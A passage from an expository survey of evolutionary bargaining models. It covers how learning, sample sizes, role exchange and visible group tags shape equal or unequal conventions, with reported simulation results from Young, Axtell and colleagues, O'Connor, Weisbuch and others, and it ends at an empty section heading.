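Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose both sides sample equally, but a tenant's utility is the square root of their share. Giving up one unit out of 50 reduces a landlord's utility by 2 per cent, but a tenant's by only about 1 per cent. The tenant is therefore more willing to accept a small certain loss to avoid losing everything, and concedes after about half as many stray demands. The formula becomes *x* × √(1 − *x*), and landlords again receive two thirds.

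Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, explains that when people within a population use samples of different sizes, the stable norm is particularly sensitive to the smallest sample anyone on a side uses. A person with a small sample needs to encounter only a few high demands to lower their own, and those lower demands become precedents for everyone else. The same holds when people are risk averse.

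Young reports an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that tested this prediction. Six people acted as buyers and bargained for 50 rounds with a computer-controlled seller over 17 units, a number chosen because it has no convenient half or third. Before each bargain, a buyer saw some of the seller's recent demands of their neighbours in a network. In one network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands. In the other, a star, the buyer in the centre saw ten demands and the other five saw two each. The seller always sampled eight of the buyers' demands. Over the last ten rounds, buyers in the first network demanded about 10 per cent more on average than buyers in the star.

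This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but not its size. With the smallest samples in the formula, buyers in the star should get only about a fifth of the units in the long run, but the bargaining norms in the experiment gave them between 9 and 14 of the 17. The trials were short and the seller made a random demand 5 per cent of the time, so the conditions were far from the limit in which errors are rare. The buyers also knew that the seller responded to past demands, so some may have held out to influence its later demands, which Young's model does not allow for.

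Records of farm contracts also support only part of the theory, the idea that conventions govern shares. Young reports that in his study with Mary Burke of several thousand Illinois farms, over 98 per cent of the contracts that shared the harvest used one of three splits: half and half, two fifths and three fifths, or one third and two thirds. In the north, the customary split was half and half. Landlords and tenants in Tazewell County almost always used it, even though the best farms there were almost twice as productive as the worst. In the south, tenants usually received three fifths or two thirds. Such uniformity is hard to explain without some role for custom. But Young and Burke attribute the regional difference to average soil quality and tenants' other sources of income, not to who knows more about past bargains, so their study does not test the theory's formula for predicting the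 shares.

In Agastya's version, each side receives some fraction of any harvest that the two demands leave unclaimed. Agastya found that receiving a larger fraction can be a disadvantage. If landlords receive half of the unclaimed harvest and tenants none, a landlord who lowers a demand that the tenant would have accepted anyway gets half of the concession back and so loses less by conceding. Landlords therefore give way after fewer errors and end up with only a third of the harvest. To keep the count simple, Agastya allows only errors one step away from a best reply.

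### Cleverer bargainers and less random errors

Young's bargainers assume that the other side will behave as it has in the past. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, consider people who think one step further. A clever landlord works out how a tenant would respond to the landlords' past demands and makes the best reply to that response, so a few stray demands by tenants have no direct effect on the landlord. This cleverness is an advantage in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed about the past, the Nash bargaining solution is still the only long-run outcome.

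The ability to recognise the other person's strategy can be more disruptive. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated a population of 100 people without roles, who copied successful strategies. When everyone had a fixed demand, the population quickly settled on equal division. When some people could instead recognise a fixed demand and ask for whatever remained, the population repeatedly spent long periods away from equal division.

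Responsive people, who give in to high demands rather than let a bargain fail, do as well as anyone in a fair population. They receive half from people who demand half and share equally with each other, so their number can drift upwards. Once they make up more than half the population, a person who demands nearly everything can earn more than half on average.

The results also depend on the kinds of errors people make. Young's basic model treats every mistaken demand as equally likely. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* describes an experiment in which departures from the best reply were partly intentional and depended on the payoffs. The paper concludes that the egalitarian solution, which gives the two sides equal gains, is the most likely long-run norm of four candidates. Intentional errors alone would make little difference to the count in Young's demand game,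 since the errors that most easily upset a convention there are already demands for a larger share. The count could change if errors became less likely the more they reduced a player's payoff, because it treats every error as equally hard to make.

### When the two populations mix

So far, unequal information or attitudes to risk have led to unequal shares. Young's other main result is that the stable division tends towards fifty-fifty when players sometimes exchange roles, which he calls "a natural consequence of mobility between classes". This summary comes from *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, Shalizi's 1999 review of Young's book *Individual Strategy and Social Structure*.

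The proof builds on the effect of the smallest sample. Suppose the two populations still differ, but anyone from either population may bargain as a landlord or as a tenant. The stability of the convention then depends on the most easily swayed person who might take each role. If that person happens to appear in several bargains in a row, their concessions can become the new precedent.

Let *g*(*x*) be the number of errors needed to make the most easily moved person concede when their share is *x*. Since the same kinds of people can appear on both sides, the same function applies to both. Landlords concede after *g*(*x*) errors and tenants after *g*(1 − *x*). People concede sooner when they have more to lose, so *g* falls as the share rises. The smaller of the two numbers is therefore largest when

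*x = 1 − x, so x = ½*

In the earlier example, landlords received two thirds because they sampled 200 bargains and tenants only 100. If members of the two populations sometimes exchange roles, a person who samples 100 bargains may also appear as a landlord. At the division of 67 and 33, about 1.5 errors, before rounding, would make such a landlord concede, compared with 3 for a tenant. The landlords' share therefore falls until it takes as many errors to make a landlord concede as a tenant. Some people still sample 200 bargains, but this no longer gives landlords a larger share.

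The argument that changing roles leads to equal division assumes that people keep their sample sizes and attitudes to risk when they do. If every landlord has access to a better archive, a tenant who becomes a landlord gains that access. The advantage then stays with the role, and the stable division remains two thirds and one third no matter how often people change places. The same applies if being a landlord makes a person rich enough to worry less about losing one bargain.

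In the limit where errors become vanishingly rare, any fixed amount of role exchange is enough. If people changed places in only one bargain out of a thousand, the necessary runs of bargains would be less likely than if they changed places half the time, but the same number of errors would be needed.

The prediction of equal division depends on errors being much rarer than exchanges. If people make errors in one bargain out of a hundred but change places in only one out of a thousand, a long run of bargains with former tenants as landlords could be less likely than a few additional errors. If exchanges become rarer along with errors, we must count them as rare events too, and equal division no longer follows. A society with very little mobility could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions in principle and still behave, for any length of time that matters, like one with fixed roles.

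Shalizi observes that most contracts between landlords and tenants are unfair even where there is some class mobility, and suggests that this is because the two sides in the theory divide only what exceeds their disagreement points.

Roles can also depend on something that bargaining changes, such as income. Ponti (1999), in *Evolutionary Stability of Inequality Structures*, studies customs based on people's relative position in society. If each person has a fixed and clear idea of their position, incomes eventually become equal. If people's ideas of their position differ and change as they learn, inequality may persist, and the richest and poorest define their own class most narrowly. Mobility in this model differs from Young's random exchanges because the outcome also depends on whom people see as above or below them.

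### Unequal rules that everyone can follow

Work on evolutionarily stable strategies seems at first to contradict Young's result. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied contests between the owner of a territory and an intruder. The same animal can be the owner in one contest and the intruder in the next. A rule such as "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" can be evolutionarily stable, and so can the opposite rule. In 1980, the economist Reinhard Selten proved that in any contest where the two sides always have different roles, a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if every departure from it does worse against the rest of the population.

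The rule "demand 70 when first, 30 when second" passes this test in the 30/50/70 game. If everyone follows it and holds each role half the time, they average 50. A newcomer who demands 50 in both roles gets 50 when first and nothing when second, for an average of 25. A newcomer who always demands 70 averages 35, and one who always demands 30 averages 30. No newcomer can do better than those who follow the rule, even though every bargain is unequal.

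The same calculation shows that equal division and the rule that favours the second party are also evolutionarily stable. With visible roles, there are thus three stable rules instead of one stable demand, and which rule the population follows depends on where it started.

The two results are consistent because all three rules can withstand a few newcomers, but overturning some takes more coinciding errors. In the example with samples of 20, overturning an unequal rule takes six errors and overturning equal division takes eight. An unequal rule can therefore last for generations, while equal division still prevails over a long enough period. *Evolutionary bargaining games* (1991) combines the two approaches. It characterises the evolutionarily stable strategies with and without different roles, then gives conditions under which random effects lead to the Nash bargaining solution as they become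 negligible.

Young's theorem is also about equality within each bargain, since people who hold each role half the time already average 50 under the unequal rule. They abandon that rule because stray demands change what people in one role expect from people in the other. This would happen even if nobody cared about fairness.

### When the roles have different moves

In the demand game, landlords and tenants both name a share, so exchanging people between the roles can make the roles equivalent. In the ultimatum game, only the proposer names a share, and both get nothing if the responder refuses it. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. But *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) reports that most proposers in experiments offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders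 often refuse offers below 30 per cent.

Fairer offers can develop even if proposers and responders never change places. In a 1995 article, *Learning to be imperfect*, John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson examined separate populations of proposers and responders. A responder who refuses 5 out of 100 loses only 5, but the proposer loses 95. Responders therefore have little reason to learn to accept small offers, and a small amount of random behaviour can keep some of them refusing. If a proposer can offer either 5, which some responders refuse, or 25, which everyone accepts, offering 25 earns more on average once more than about 21 per cent of responders refuse 5. Such refusals discourage very low offers, but they need not lead to an equal split.

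In other models, each person plays both roles, with an offer to make as proposer and a minimum to accept as responder. Ichinose and Sayama's simulations show that changing places is not enough to produce fairness, even though everyone is sometimes a responder. In a population of 1,000 people who played both roles, without random variation in their decisions, offers stayed low and minimum acceptable offers fell almost to zero. Even when responders are also proposers at other times, a person who refuses a poor offer bears the whole loss, while any improvement in later offers benefits every responder.

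Changing places matters more if a person's behaviour in one role constrains their behaviour in the other. Ichinose and Sayama describe a 2002 model by Karen Page and Martin Nowak in which people tend to offer the least they would accept themselves. Suppose some people offer 30 and refuse anything less, while others do the same with 40. When two people of the same type play both roles, each receives 100 in total. When the types meet, the 40 type refuses the offer of 30, so neither gets anything from it. The 30 type accepts the offer of 40, which leaves 60 for the 40 type.

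If the two types are equally common, the 40 type averages 80 and the 30 type averages 70. The 40 type grows once it exceeds 40 per cent of the population, while the 30 type must exceed 60 per cent. The population therefore moves towards equal division more easily than away from it, much as in Young's error count. When offers exceed half, the lower type has the advantage. A 60 type that meets a 50 type keeps only 40, while the 50 type receives 60. This explanation holds only if each type's offer equals the minimum it will accept, but in an earlier experiment by Ichinose the average offer was 46.7 per cent and the average minimum was 37.4 per cent.

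Reputation can connect the two roles without requiring players to behave the same way in both. In a 2000 model by Nowak, Page and Karl Sigmund, proposers know what responders have been willing to accept. A responder who accepts little can expect poor offers from later proposers, so refusing a poor offer can lead to better offers that make up for the loss. Ichinose and Sayama object that proposers might avoid responders known for demanding a lot. If they could, a reputation for refusing low offers would bring a responder better bargains but fewer of them.

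David Rand and colleagues showed in 2013 that fairness can also evolve among anonymous people who play both roles, if selection is noisy enough. As with separate populations, noise allows some people who refuse low offers to survive, and proposers adapt to them. Ichinose and Sayama instead let each person's offers and minimum acceptable offers vary randomly from one decision to the next. Average offers rose because proposers needed a margin of safety, but the average minimum rose only when players also had a probability of about 0.8 or higher of trying again after a refusal. The responder could then wait for a better offer from the same proposer. The two kept their roles throughout these attempts, so the responder gained from being able to wait, not from the prospect of becoming the proposer.

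## Why permanent groups can settle on unequal shares

When permanent groups settle on an unequal convention, the same people get the smaller share, 30, for as long as it lasts. In Young's model, even landlords and tenants who never change places divide equally in the long run, provided the two sides are alike. But this may take much longer than any society lasts, and Axtell and colleagues built their model to study what happens before then.

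They changed two of Young's assumptions. People no longer share a record of past bargains, so each person relies on the demands of their own last *m* opponents. And people bargain with members of their own group as well as with outsiders, so a group can have one convention for insiders and another for outsiders.

### One group with private memories

The simplest version of the model has no tags. In each period, *N* people play *N*/2 bargains in random pairs, so each person bargains about once. Each player uses best reply, with an error rate of ε.

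In one run with 100 people, memories of 10 opponents and an ε of 0.2, the population was close to the equity norm after 80 periods. In another run, started from different memories, it was in the fractious state after 150 periods. Someone who has met only High and Low demanders never has a reason to demand Medium, because it would succeed only against Low, where High would earn more. They demand High if more than three sevenths of the opponents they remember demanded Low, and otherwise demand Low. As their memories change, people keep switching between the two demands. They receive only about a quarter of the resource on average, but no class of permanently poor people forms.

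Axtell and colleagues then measured how long a population takes to move from the fractious state to equal division. With 10 people and an ε of 0.1, it took more than 100,000 periods on average when each person remembered 13 opponents, and about a million when each remembered 18. Someone who bargained once a day would take about 2,700 years to complete a million bargains. The waiting time also grows exponentially with the number of people, but it can be much shorter if people bargain mainly with their neighbours, because a small neighbourhood can change first.

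Physicists call this broken ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state over an unlimited period does not depend on where it started. Random errors make the bargaining model ergodic, because some sequence of errors can lead from any state to any other. Ergodicity is broken in practice when a population is very unlikely to leave its current region in the time it has. If the chance of escape is one in a million per period, a society that lasts 500 periods has a 1 in 2,000 chance of escaping. This is below the cut-off of 1 in 1,000 that Axtell and colleagues suggest, so the society's starting memories matter more than the long-run prediction.

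They used simulations because the model has too many possible states for exact calculation. With just 10 people who have 10 memories each, there are about 1.6 billion billion states, even ignoring the order of the memories.

### Two groups with meaningless tags

Now suppose that half the people carry a blue tag and the other half carry a brown one. Blues and Browns have equally long memories and follow the same rule, but everyone keeps separate memories of the two groups.

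Learning now consists of three separate processes, because Blues bargain with Blues, Browns with Browns, and Blues with Browns. Either the equity norm or the fractious state can develop within each group, as in a population without tags. A discriminatory convention can also develop between the groups.

Axtell and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with four runs, each with 50 people of each type, memories of 20 opponents and an ε of 0.2. The runs differed only in their starting memories and in chance. The averages in the table leave out errors, count the fractious state as worth 30 per bargain, and assume that half of everyone's bargains are with the other group.

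| Periods | Among Blues | Among Browns | Between the groups | Average for a Blue | Average for a Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal | Equal | Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | Equal | Fractious | Equal | 50 | 40 |
| 225 | Equal | Equal | Blues 70, Browns 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 260 | Equal | Fractious | Blues 70, Browns 30 | 60 | 30 |

The 70–30 split persists because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. This doesn't require Blues and Browns to dislike each other or believe that Blues deserve more.

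Axtell and colleagues were most interested in the run that ended with an equal upper group and a fractious lower one, which they describe as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". In the model, domination does not divide the lower group, and the group's divisions do not make it easier to dominate. A Brown's demands on other Browns depend only on how Browns have treated that person before, so a poor result against a Blue does not change them. A fractious upper group could just as easily dominate a united lower group.

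The four runs show that each outcome is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Axtell and colleagues give no frequencies.

### Why unequal conventions last so long

Axtell and colleagues state that, when memories are long and the population is large compared with the length of a memory, equal division both within and between the groups is still the only stochastically stable outcome. As in Young's error counts, equal division has the advantage because it takes more unusual demands to upset. A Blue who demands 70 from Browns lowers this demand once more than 2/7 (about 29 per cent) of the remembered Browns asked for Medium instead of Low. Under equal division, a person lowers their demand only once more than 2/5 (40 per cent) of the remembered opponents demanded High.

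But when memories are private, a convention changes only if one person finds enough stray demands in memory and the other group also learns that it can ask for something different. A Brown gets 30 for certain by demanding Low, so asking for 50 is worthwhile only if more than three fifths of the Blues they remember demanded Medium. The table gives the thresholds for the easiest route in each direction.

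| Change of convention | One group lowers its demand when it remembers | The other group raises its demand when it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| From 70/30 to equal division | more than 2/7 Medium demands | more than 3/5 Medium demands |
| From equal division to 70/30 | more than 2/5 High demands | more than 5/7 Low demands |

Both steps are harder when the population starts from equal division. But leaving the 70/30 convention is also very hard when only one person remembers each mistaken demand. With an ε of 0.2, Browns ask for Medium (half) by mistake in about 7 per cent of their bargains with Blues. With memories of 20, only about 0.2 per cent of Blues will remember enough of these mistakes to make Medium their best reply, so a group of 50 will usually have no such Blue. Even if one Blue starts asking for Medium, Browns continue to meet 49 others who ask for 70.

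Six mistakes could in principle be enough to start the change. A Blue who has just met six Browns mistakenly asking for Medium will demand Medium in the next 15 bargains with Browns, until the oldest mistake drops out of memory. If nearly all of those bargains were with the same Brown, who met hardly any other Blues in the meantime, this Brown would start asking for Medium too. The two could then sustain each other's new demands and spread them to others. But with 50 Browns to meet, such a run of encounters is extremely unlikely. This does not affect the long-run result, which concerns the limit in which errors become so rare that waiting for them takes longer than waiting for any particular run of meetings.

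Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long class conventions last. Even with only 10 people of each type, memories of 10 and an ε of 0.1, which should have made change relatively easy, moves from classes to equality were too rare to study systematically. In their earlier simulations without tags, populations reached equality in about a thousand periods on average.

Part of the difference is that people in the fractious state have already met a mixture of demands. Someone whose last ten opponents made four Low, three Medium and three High demands expects 35 from demanding Medium, more than from demanding Low or High. A Brown used to meeting High demands would need to remember seven Medium demands out of ten before Medium became clearly better than Low. The simulations are therefore good evidence that class conventions last longer than the fractious state, but they don't show how much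 longer.

The long-run advantage of equality may also depend on people not recognising the classes. Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006), in *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, point out that only an outside observer can see the classes in the original model, because the people in it remember individual demands. They changed the model so that people form an explicit idea of the dominant class once there is one. Class behaviour may then become stochastically stable, so even unlimited time would not guarantee a return to equality.

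### Repeating the simulations

Other researchers have found discrimination harder to produce than the four runs might suggest. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues rebuilt the model in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* and confirmed the main results for a population without tags, including the growth of waiting times with memory length. But when they used 100 people with two tags and memories of 20, as in the original runs, discrimination never appeared. They contacted Axtell to check that they were using the same decision rule. To get discrimination, they had to reduce the population to 10 people of each type, with memories of 5 and an ε of 0.05, and even then it was rare.

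The starting memories probably explain much of this. If someone remembers each of the three demands equally often, demanding Low brings an average of 30, Medium about 33 and High about 23, so completely random memories favour Medium. Longer memories are more likely to contain a nearly even mix of demands, and in a larger group the people with uneven memories have less influence. Chance therefore matters more in small groups with short memories.

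Axtell and colleagues started their run without tags from memories scattered around a different point, where all three demands have the same expected payoff and about 43 per cent of remembered demands are Low, 17 per cent Medium and 40 per cent High. If they started the runs with tags in a similar way, small accidents would have been much more likely to lead to discrimination.

Poza and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, in which people reply only to the most common demand in their memory, and discrimination appeared much more often. This rule removes the advantage that random memories give to Medium, since a person who most often remembers Low replies with High, and one who most often remembers High replies with Low. How often discrimination appears thus depends on how people use their experience, even when they all use it in the same way.

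In the model without tags, equality also developed more slowly when people started with no experience. After a first random bargain, each person remembers one demand, and two thirds of them reply to it with High or Low. The population therefore moves towards the fractious state before errors bring back enough Medium demands. Poza and colleagues conclude that starting without experience changes how long equality takes to develop but not the long-run outcome.

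Discrimination can also develop when people bargain only with their neighbours. In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) placed 50 people of each type at random on a 10 by 10 grid and let each bargain with the eight people around them. Everyone replied to the most common demand they remembered. In about 81 per cent of 10,000 runs, each of the three kinds of bargain settled into a single pattern, and all the patterns from the original model appeared.

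In many of the remaining runs, clusters within the same group had settled into different patterns. Some clusters were cut off from each other, and others were joined by only a few links. People on the border of a cluster kept changing their demands as they met neighbours from both sides, which stopped either pattern from spreading. People who share a tag therefore don't always follow the same convention.

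### The claim that groups make inequity likely

O'Connor makes a stronger claim than Axtell, Epstein and Young in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) and her later survey. She argues that inequity is to be expected wherever people belong to visible groups, adjust their behaviour to the group of the person they meet, and learn to do what benefits them. The groups need not differ in skill or preferences, and nobody needs to be prejudiced.

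A small change to the fractious state shows how this can happen. Suppose Blues and Browns demand only High or Low from each other, and people copy successful members of their own group. If 4/7 of each group demands High, both demands earn an average of 30. Now suppose that 59 per cent of Blues and 55 per cent of Browns happen to demand High. A Blue who demands High succeeds with the 45 per cent of Browns who demand Low, and so averages 31.5. A Brown who demands High succeeds with only 41 per cent of Blues and averages 28.7.

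High therefore spreads among Blues and declines among Browns, which widens the difference further. In a population without groups, an increase in High demanders corrects itself because two High demanders who meet fail to reach a bargain. With groups, when more Blues demand High, Browns earn less from demanding High, so fewer Browns do so and Blues who demand High succeed more often. The process ends when all Blues demand High and all Browns demand Low.

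The resulting convention is unequal but wastes nothing, so the groups would not become more efficient by leaving it. The number of possible demands also matters. With three demands, one of the three conventions between groups is equal. O'Connor's book also uses versions with five or seven demands, and if these are spaced evenly around half, only one convention in five or one in seven is equal. The conventions are not necessarily equally likely, but adding demands creates more ways to settle on unequal shares.

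Groups can have an even stronger effect when an equal division is not one of the stable outcomes. O'Connor gives the example of two people who must do different jobs to succeed, such as paid work and housework. If everyone can see who is a man and who is a woman, a society can coordinate by giving one job to men and the other to women. When one job is better, this rule also gives one group a lasting advantage. Without visible categories, neither the efficient coordination nor the lasting advantage would be possible in this way.

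These arguments show that inequity can arise without prejudice or coercion, but not that real inequities did. O'Connor acknowledges that people in the basic model bargain freely and learn from the results, whereas colonial rule and slavery involved force. She also notes that the groups Axtell, Epstein and Young simulated reached the fair outcome most often, although they consistently reached unfair ones too. Whether inequity is likely, rather than just possible, therefore depends on further assumptions about learning and the game.

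### Unequal work for equal pay

Equal shares may be unfair if one person has done more of the work. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) therefore distinguishes inequality, in which one group receives more, from inequity, in which equal contributions do not bring equal rewards. Its examples include women who do more of the work of running a household, and women who receive less credit than men for joint research.

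In the game, two people first choose how much effort to put into a project. They can shirk, work or toil, which leaves them with 6, 5 or 4 units of benefit from their free time. The project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks while the other only works. If it succeeds, it produces 10 units, and each person demands 4, 5 or 6 of them. If the demands total more than 10, neither person gets anything from the project, but both keep the benefit of their free time.

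This produces nine stable conventions of five types between two groups. Two of the types are equitable because they give everyone a total of 10. In one, everyone works and receives half. In the second, one group shirks and receives 4 while the other toils and receives 6. If one group shirks and the other toils but they split the product equally, the shirkers get a total of 11 and the toilers 9.

Cochran and O'Connor simulated two groups whose members copied successful people in their own group, using 100 million random starting points. They then let people's demands depend on how much effort their partner had made. Finally, they had people choose the best reply to opponents they remembered instead of imitating others, in a population of 10 with memories of 10. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each type of convention.

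| Effort and division of the product | Total payoffs | Imitation, fixed demands | Imitation, demands depend on effort | Best reply, demands depend on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, 5 each | 10, 10 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| One shirks for 4, the other toils for 6 | 10, 10 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| One shirks, the other toils, 5 each | 11, 9 | 33.4 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| Both work, one gets 6, the other 4 | 11, 9 | 16.6 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
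| One shirks for 6, the other toils for 4 | 12, 8 | 18.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

With fixed demands, about 69 per cent of runs ended in inequity. Unequal work for equal pay was the most common result, and it became even more common under imitation when people could take their partner's effort into account. This ability does not let hard workers insist on a larger share, because having worked harder does not change the best reply once the work is done. A hard worker whose partner demands 5 still gets nothing from the project by asking for 6.

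In the remaining 9 per cent of runs with imitation and demands that depended on effort, some members of one group worked harder than others. Members of the other group learned to demand less from the harder workers, much as an employer pays a bonus.

Inequity is common partly because most of the available conventions are inequitable. Three of the nine are equitable, so choosing one at random would produce equity a third of the time, close to the 31 per cent that Cochran and O'Connor found with fixed demands. Learning did favour the convention in which everyone works and receives half, which won 20 per cent of the time, compared with the one in nine expected from random choice. But it made the other two equitable conventions together less common than random choice would.

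Changing the payoffs did not make equity the usual result under imitation. Groups reached equity in 40 per cent of runs when the possible shares were 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and in 28 per cent when they were 45, 50 and 55. Even when the project was extremely valuable, they reached it in at most 44 per cent of runs. Under best reply, about 51 per cent of runs ended in equity. Larger populations more often reached the convention in which everyone works and receives half. Poza and colleagues likewise had difficulty producing discrimination in large groups.

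The comparison with a population without groups supports O'Connor's argument more clearly. There, everyone worked and received half in 60 per cent of runs. In another 27 per cent, everyone demanded half of the product, but some people shirked while others toiled. Individual bargains could then be inequitable, but all strategies had the same average payoff because shirkers sometimes met each other and the project failed. When the population is divided into groups, members of a group that shirks avoid these failures because they can rely on the other group to toil.

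### Whether discrimination emerges or only persists

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, questions whether classes really emerge in these models from an equal start. Instead of remembering opponents' demands, each person in Weisbuch's version keeps a score for each of their own possible demands. After a bargain, the scores change as follows:

*new score = (1 − γ) × old score + payoff from that demand*

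Each person keeps separate scores for each group. The two demands that the person did not make get a payoff of zero, so their scores fade. The chance of choosing a demand is proportional to exp(β × score), where a larger β makes people stick more closely to what has worked best.

Weisbuch simulated two groups of 100, with γ at 0.05 and β at 2. One group started with no clear preference among the three demands, while the other group's starting scores varied from run to run. The groups settled on a High/Low convention when the second group already leaned towards High, but never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve existing discrimination, such as the inequalities left by wars and invasions, but does not create classes in a previously equal society.

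This conclusion can be reconciled with the results of Cochran and O'Connor. Their imitation model has no random errors, so two groups with exactly the same starting proportions would change in the same way and never end up with different demands. Cochran and O'Connor drew the starting proportions separately for each group, so one group nearly always began with some advantage. Their percentages therefore measure how often such differences lead to inequity, rather than how often inequity arises between groups that start out identical.

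However, the difference can be small and need not have a historical cause. Near the fractious mixture, a few extra High demanders in one group are enough, as the example with 59 and 55 per cent shows. Under the original best-reply rule, Poza and colleagues also found discrimination between small groups that started with random memories. Chance can create discrimination in some versions of the model, but Weisbuch's result and the failed attempts with 100 people cast doubt on whether chance alone would often do so in large groups that start from neutral expectations.

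Weisbuch's version supports persistence more strongly than the original because its discriminatory conventions are permanent, not just long-lasting. This depends on people experimenting less as their scores settle. For someone in the lower group, the score for Low settles at 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6 and the other scores fade towards zero. That person then tries a different demand only about once in 80,000 bargains. In the runs by Axtell and colleagues, people in the lower group asked for half by mistake about once in 15 bargains with the upper group, however often this had failed before. How long discrimination lasts in these models therefore depends heavily on how often people who are used to getting 30 still ask for 50.

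## What undoes an unequal convention

In the models so far, someone who received 30 could change only their demands, because tags were permanent and everyone read them correctly. Some later models relax these assumptions. Others keep the groups permanent and examine how people might still overturn the convention.

### When people can change their tag

Suppose that Blues take 70 and Reds 30 when they meet, that members of the same group split equally, and that half of everyone's bargains are within their own group. A Red averages 40. A Red who took on the blue tag and behaved like a Blue would get 50 from Blues and 70 from other Reds, averaging 60. The tag alone would not help, because a Red who wore it but kept demanding 30 from Blues and 50 from Reds would still average 40.

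Each Red who changes leaves the remaining Reds worse off, because fewer people will split equally with them. The last Red would get only 30 from everyone. Once that person has changed too, no one can use the rule "Blues 70, Reds 30" to decide what to demand, and the population again has no visible roles.

Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, simulated 50 Blues and 50 Reds who could demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. In each round, everyone bargained with everyone else, then sometimes copied the tag and demands of a more successful member of their own group. Each person also had a 2 per cent chance per round of copying only the tag of someone from either group. Equal division became much more common than with fixed tags, even when Blues had a much better disagreement point.

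When only Reds could change their tags, they took on the blue tag and equal division was again likely. When only Blues could, they tended to adopt a tag that set them apart, and ended up demanding High while Reds demanded Low. Blues gain from being recognisable because Reds concede only to people they take for Blues.

In some runs, inequality persisted even though everyone wore the same tag. Blues still demanded 6 and Reds 4, because people copied demands only from their own group. When two Blues met, they therefore failed to agree. If half of a Blue's partners are Blues, demanding 6 is better than taking a certain 4 only when a failed bargain is worth more than 2 to that Blue.

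Very little movement between tags may be enough to undo an unequal convention. In the model in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), discrimination became much rarer when people had a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of picking a new tag and new demands at random. When people instead copied someone from the other group 1 per cent of the time, discrimination between people with different tags disappeared.

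All these simulations began with random demands, so they show that changeable tags can prevent an unequal convention from forming, but not that they can undo an established one. However, the first Red to pass as a Blue would gain 20 per bargain on average, which suggests that an established convention would be vulnerable too.

### When others misread the tag

People may also keep their tags but have others misread them. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues gave Blues a disagreement point of 3 and Reds one of 0, then varied how often others mistook members of one group for the other. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with Blues demanding High and Reds demanding Low.

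| How often others make the mistake | Mistaking Blues for Reds | Mistaking Reds for Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 72 |
| 25% of the time | 10 | 56 |
| 50% of the time | 3 | 46 |
| 75% of the time | 0 | 6 |

Mistaking a Blue for a Red damages the convention far more than mistaking a Red for a Blue. If a Red takes a Blue for another Red, the Red demands 5 while the Blue demands 6, and the bargain fails. If a Blue takes a Red for another Blue, the Blue demands 5 and the Red demands 4, so the bargain succeeds and the Blue loses only one unit.

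The payoffs also explain where the percentages drop. Suppose the convention is in place and others take Blues for Reds with probability *e*. Some people who look like Reds are then really Blues. Allowing for them, a Blue who meets someone with a red tag does better by demanding 6 than 5 only if

*6 > 5 + 5e − 2e²*

This holds until *e* reaches about 0.22. When the mistakes are about Reds instead, a Red should keep conceding to people who look like Blues until others mistake Reds for Blues two thirds of the time. In the simulations, the convention became rare as the rate of mistakes rose from 0 to 25 per cent in the first case and from 50 to 75 per cent in the second, as these thresholds predict.

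Popa-Wyatt and colleagues conclude that fairly small changes to the markers of gender or race might disrupt inequality without abolishing the categories. Their figures support this mainly for the markers of the powerful group. When Reds, the less powerful group, were misidentified in a quarter of their encounters, Blues still had the advantage in more than half the runs.

In another version, tags varied by degrees and people treated anyone with a similar enough tag as part of their own group. Runs that ended with similar tags in both groups usually ended in equal division. But tags and demands developed together, so this result alone doesn't show that similar tags caused equal division.

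Institutions can also hide tags, as anonymous auditions do, so that individuals don't have to disguise themselves. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues note that passing as a member of another group can cause distress, and they don't think anyone has a duty to do it. They also discuss the objection that a society which stops recognising groups may overlook injustices those groups still suffer.

### Why clear and lasting markers persist

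If ambiguity weakens an unequal convention, people who benefit from it have a reason to rely on clear markers. Kofi Bright and colleagues use this to explain why capitalist societies have so often organised work and rewards by race. They argue that racial markers are relatively easy to see, hard to change and passed on from parents to children.

In one simulation, members of a powerful group could identify the other group by either of two tags. One tag was always correct, while the other sometimes led them to mistake outsiders for members of their own group, and so to demand half when they could have got two thirds. The powerful group learned to rely on the correct tag, and discrimination was as common as before. Making one tag less reliable may therefore do little to reduce discrimination if another remains reliable. A similar preference was reported for tags that the weaker group could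 not change.

Some historical laws kept markers clear in this way. European colonies often had sumptuary laws that barred racially dominated groups from wearing jewellery or clothes associated with more advantaged groups. In the United States, the "one-drop rule" classed anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, which settled how to treat people whose parents came from different groups.

The simulation shows why people might come to rely on a clear marker once it is available. It doesn't show that race acquired its role in this way, because the modellers supplied both tags and gave one group more power from the start. Kofi Bright and colleagues rely on historians for the origins of racial capitalism.

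### Deliberate defiance

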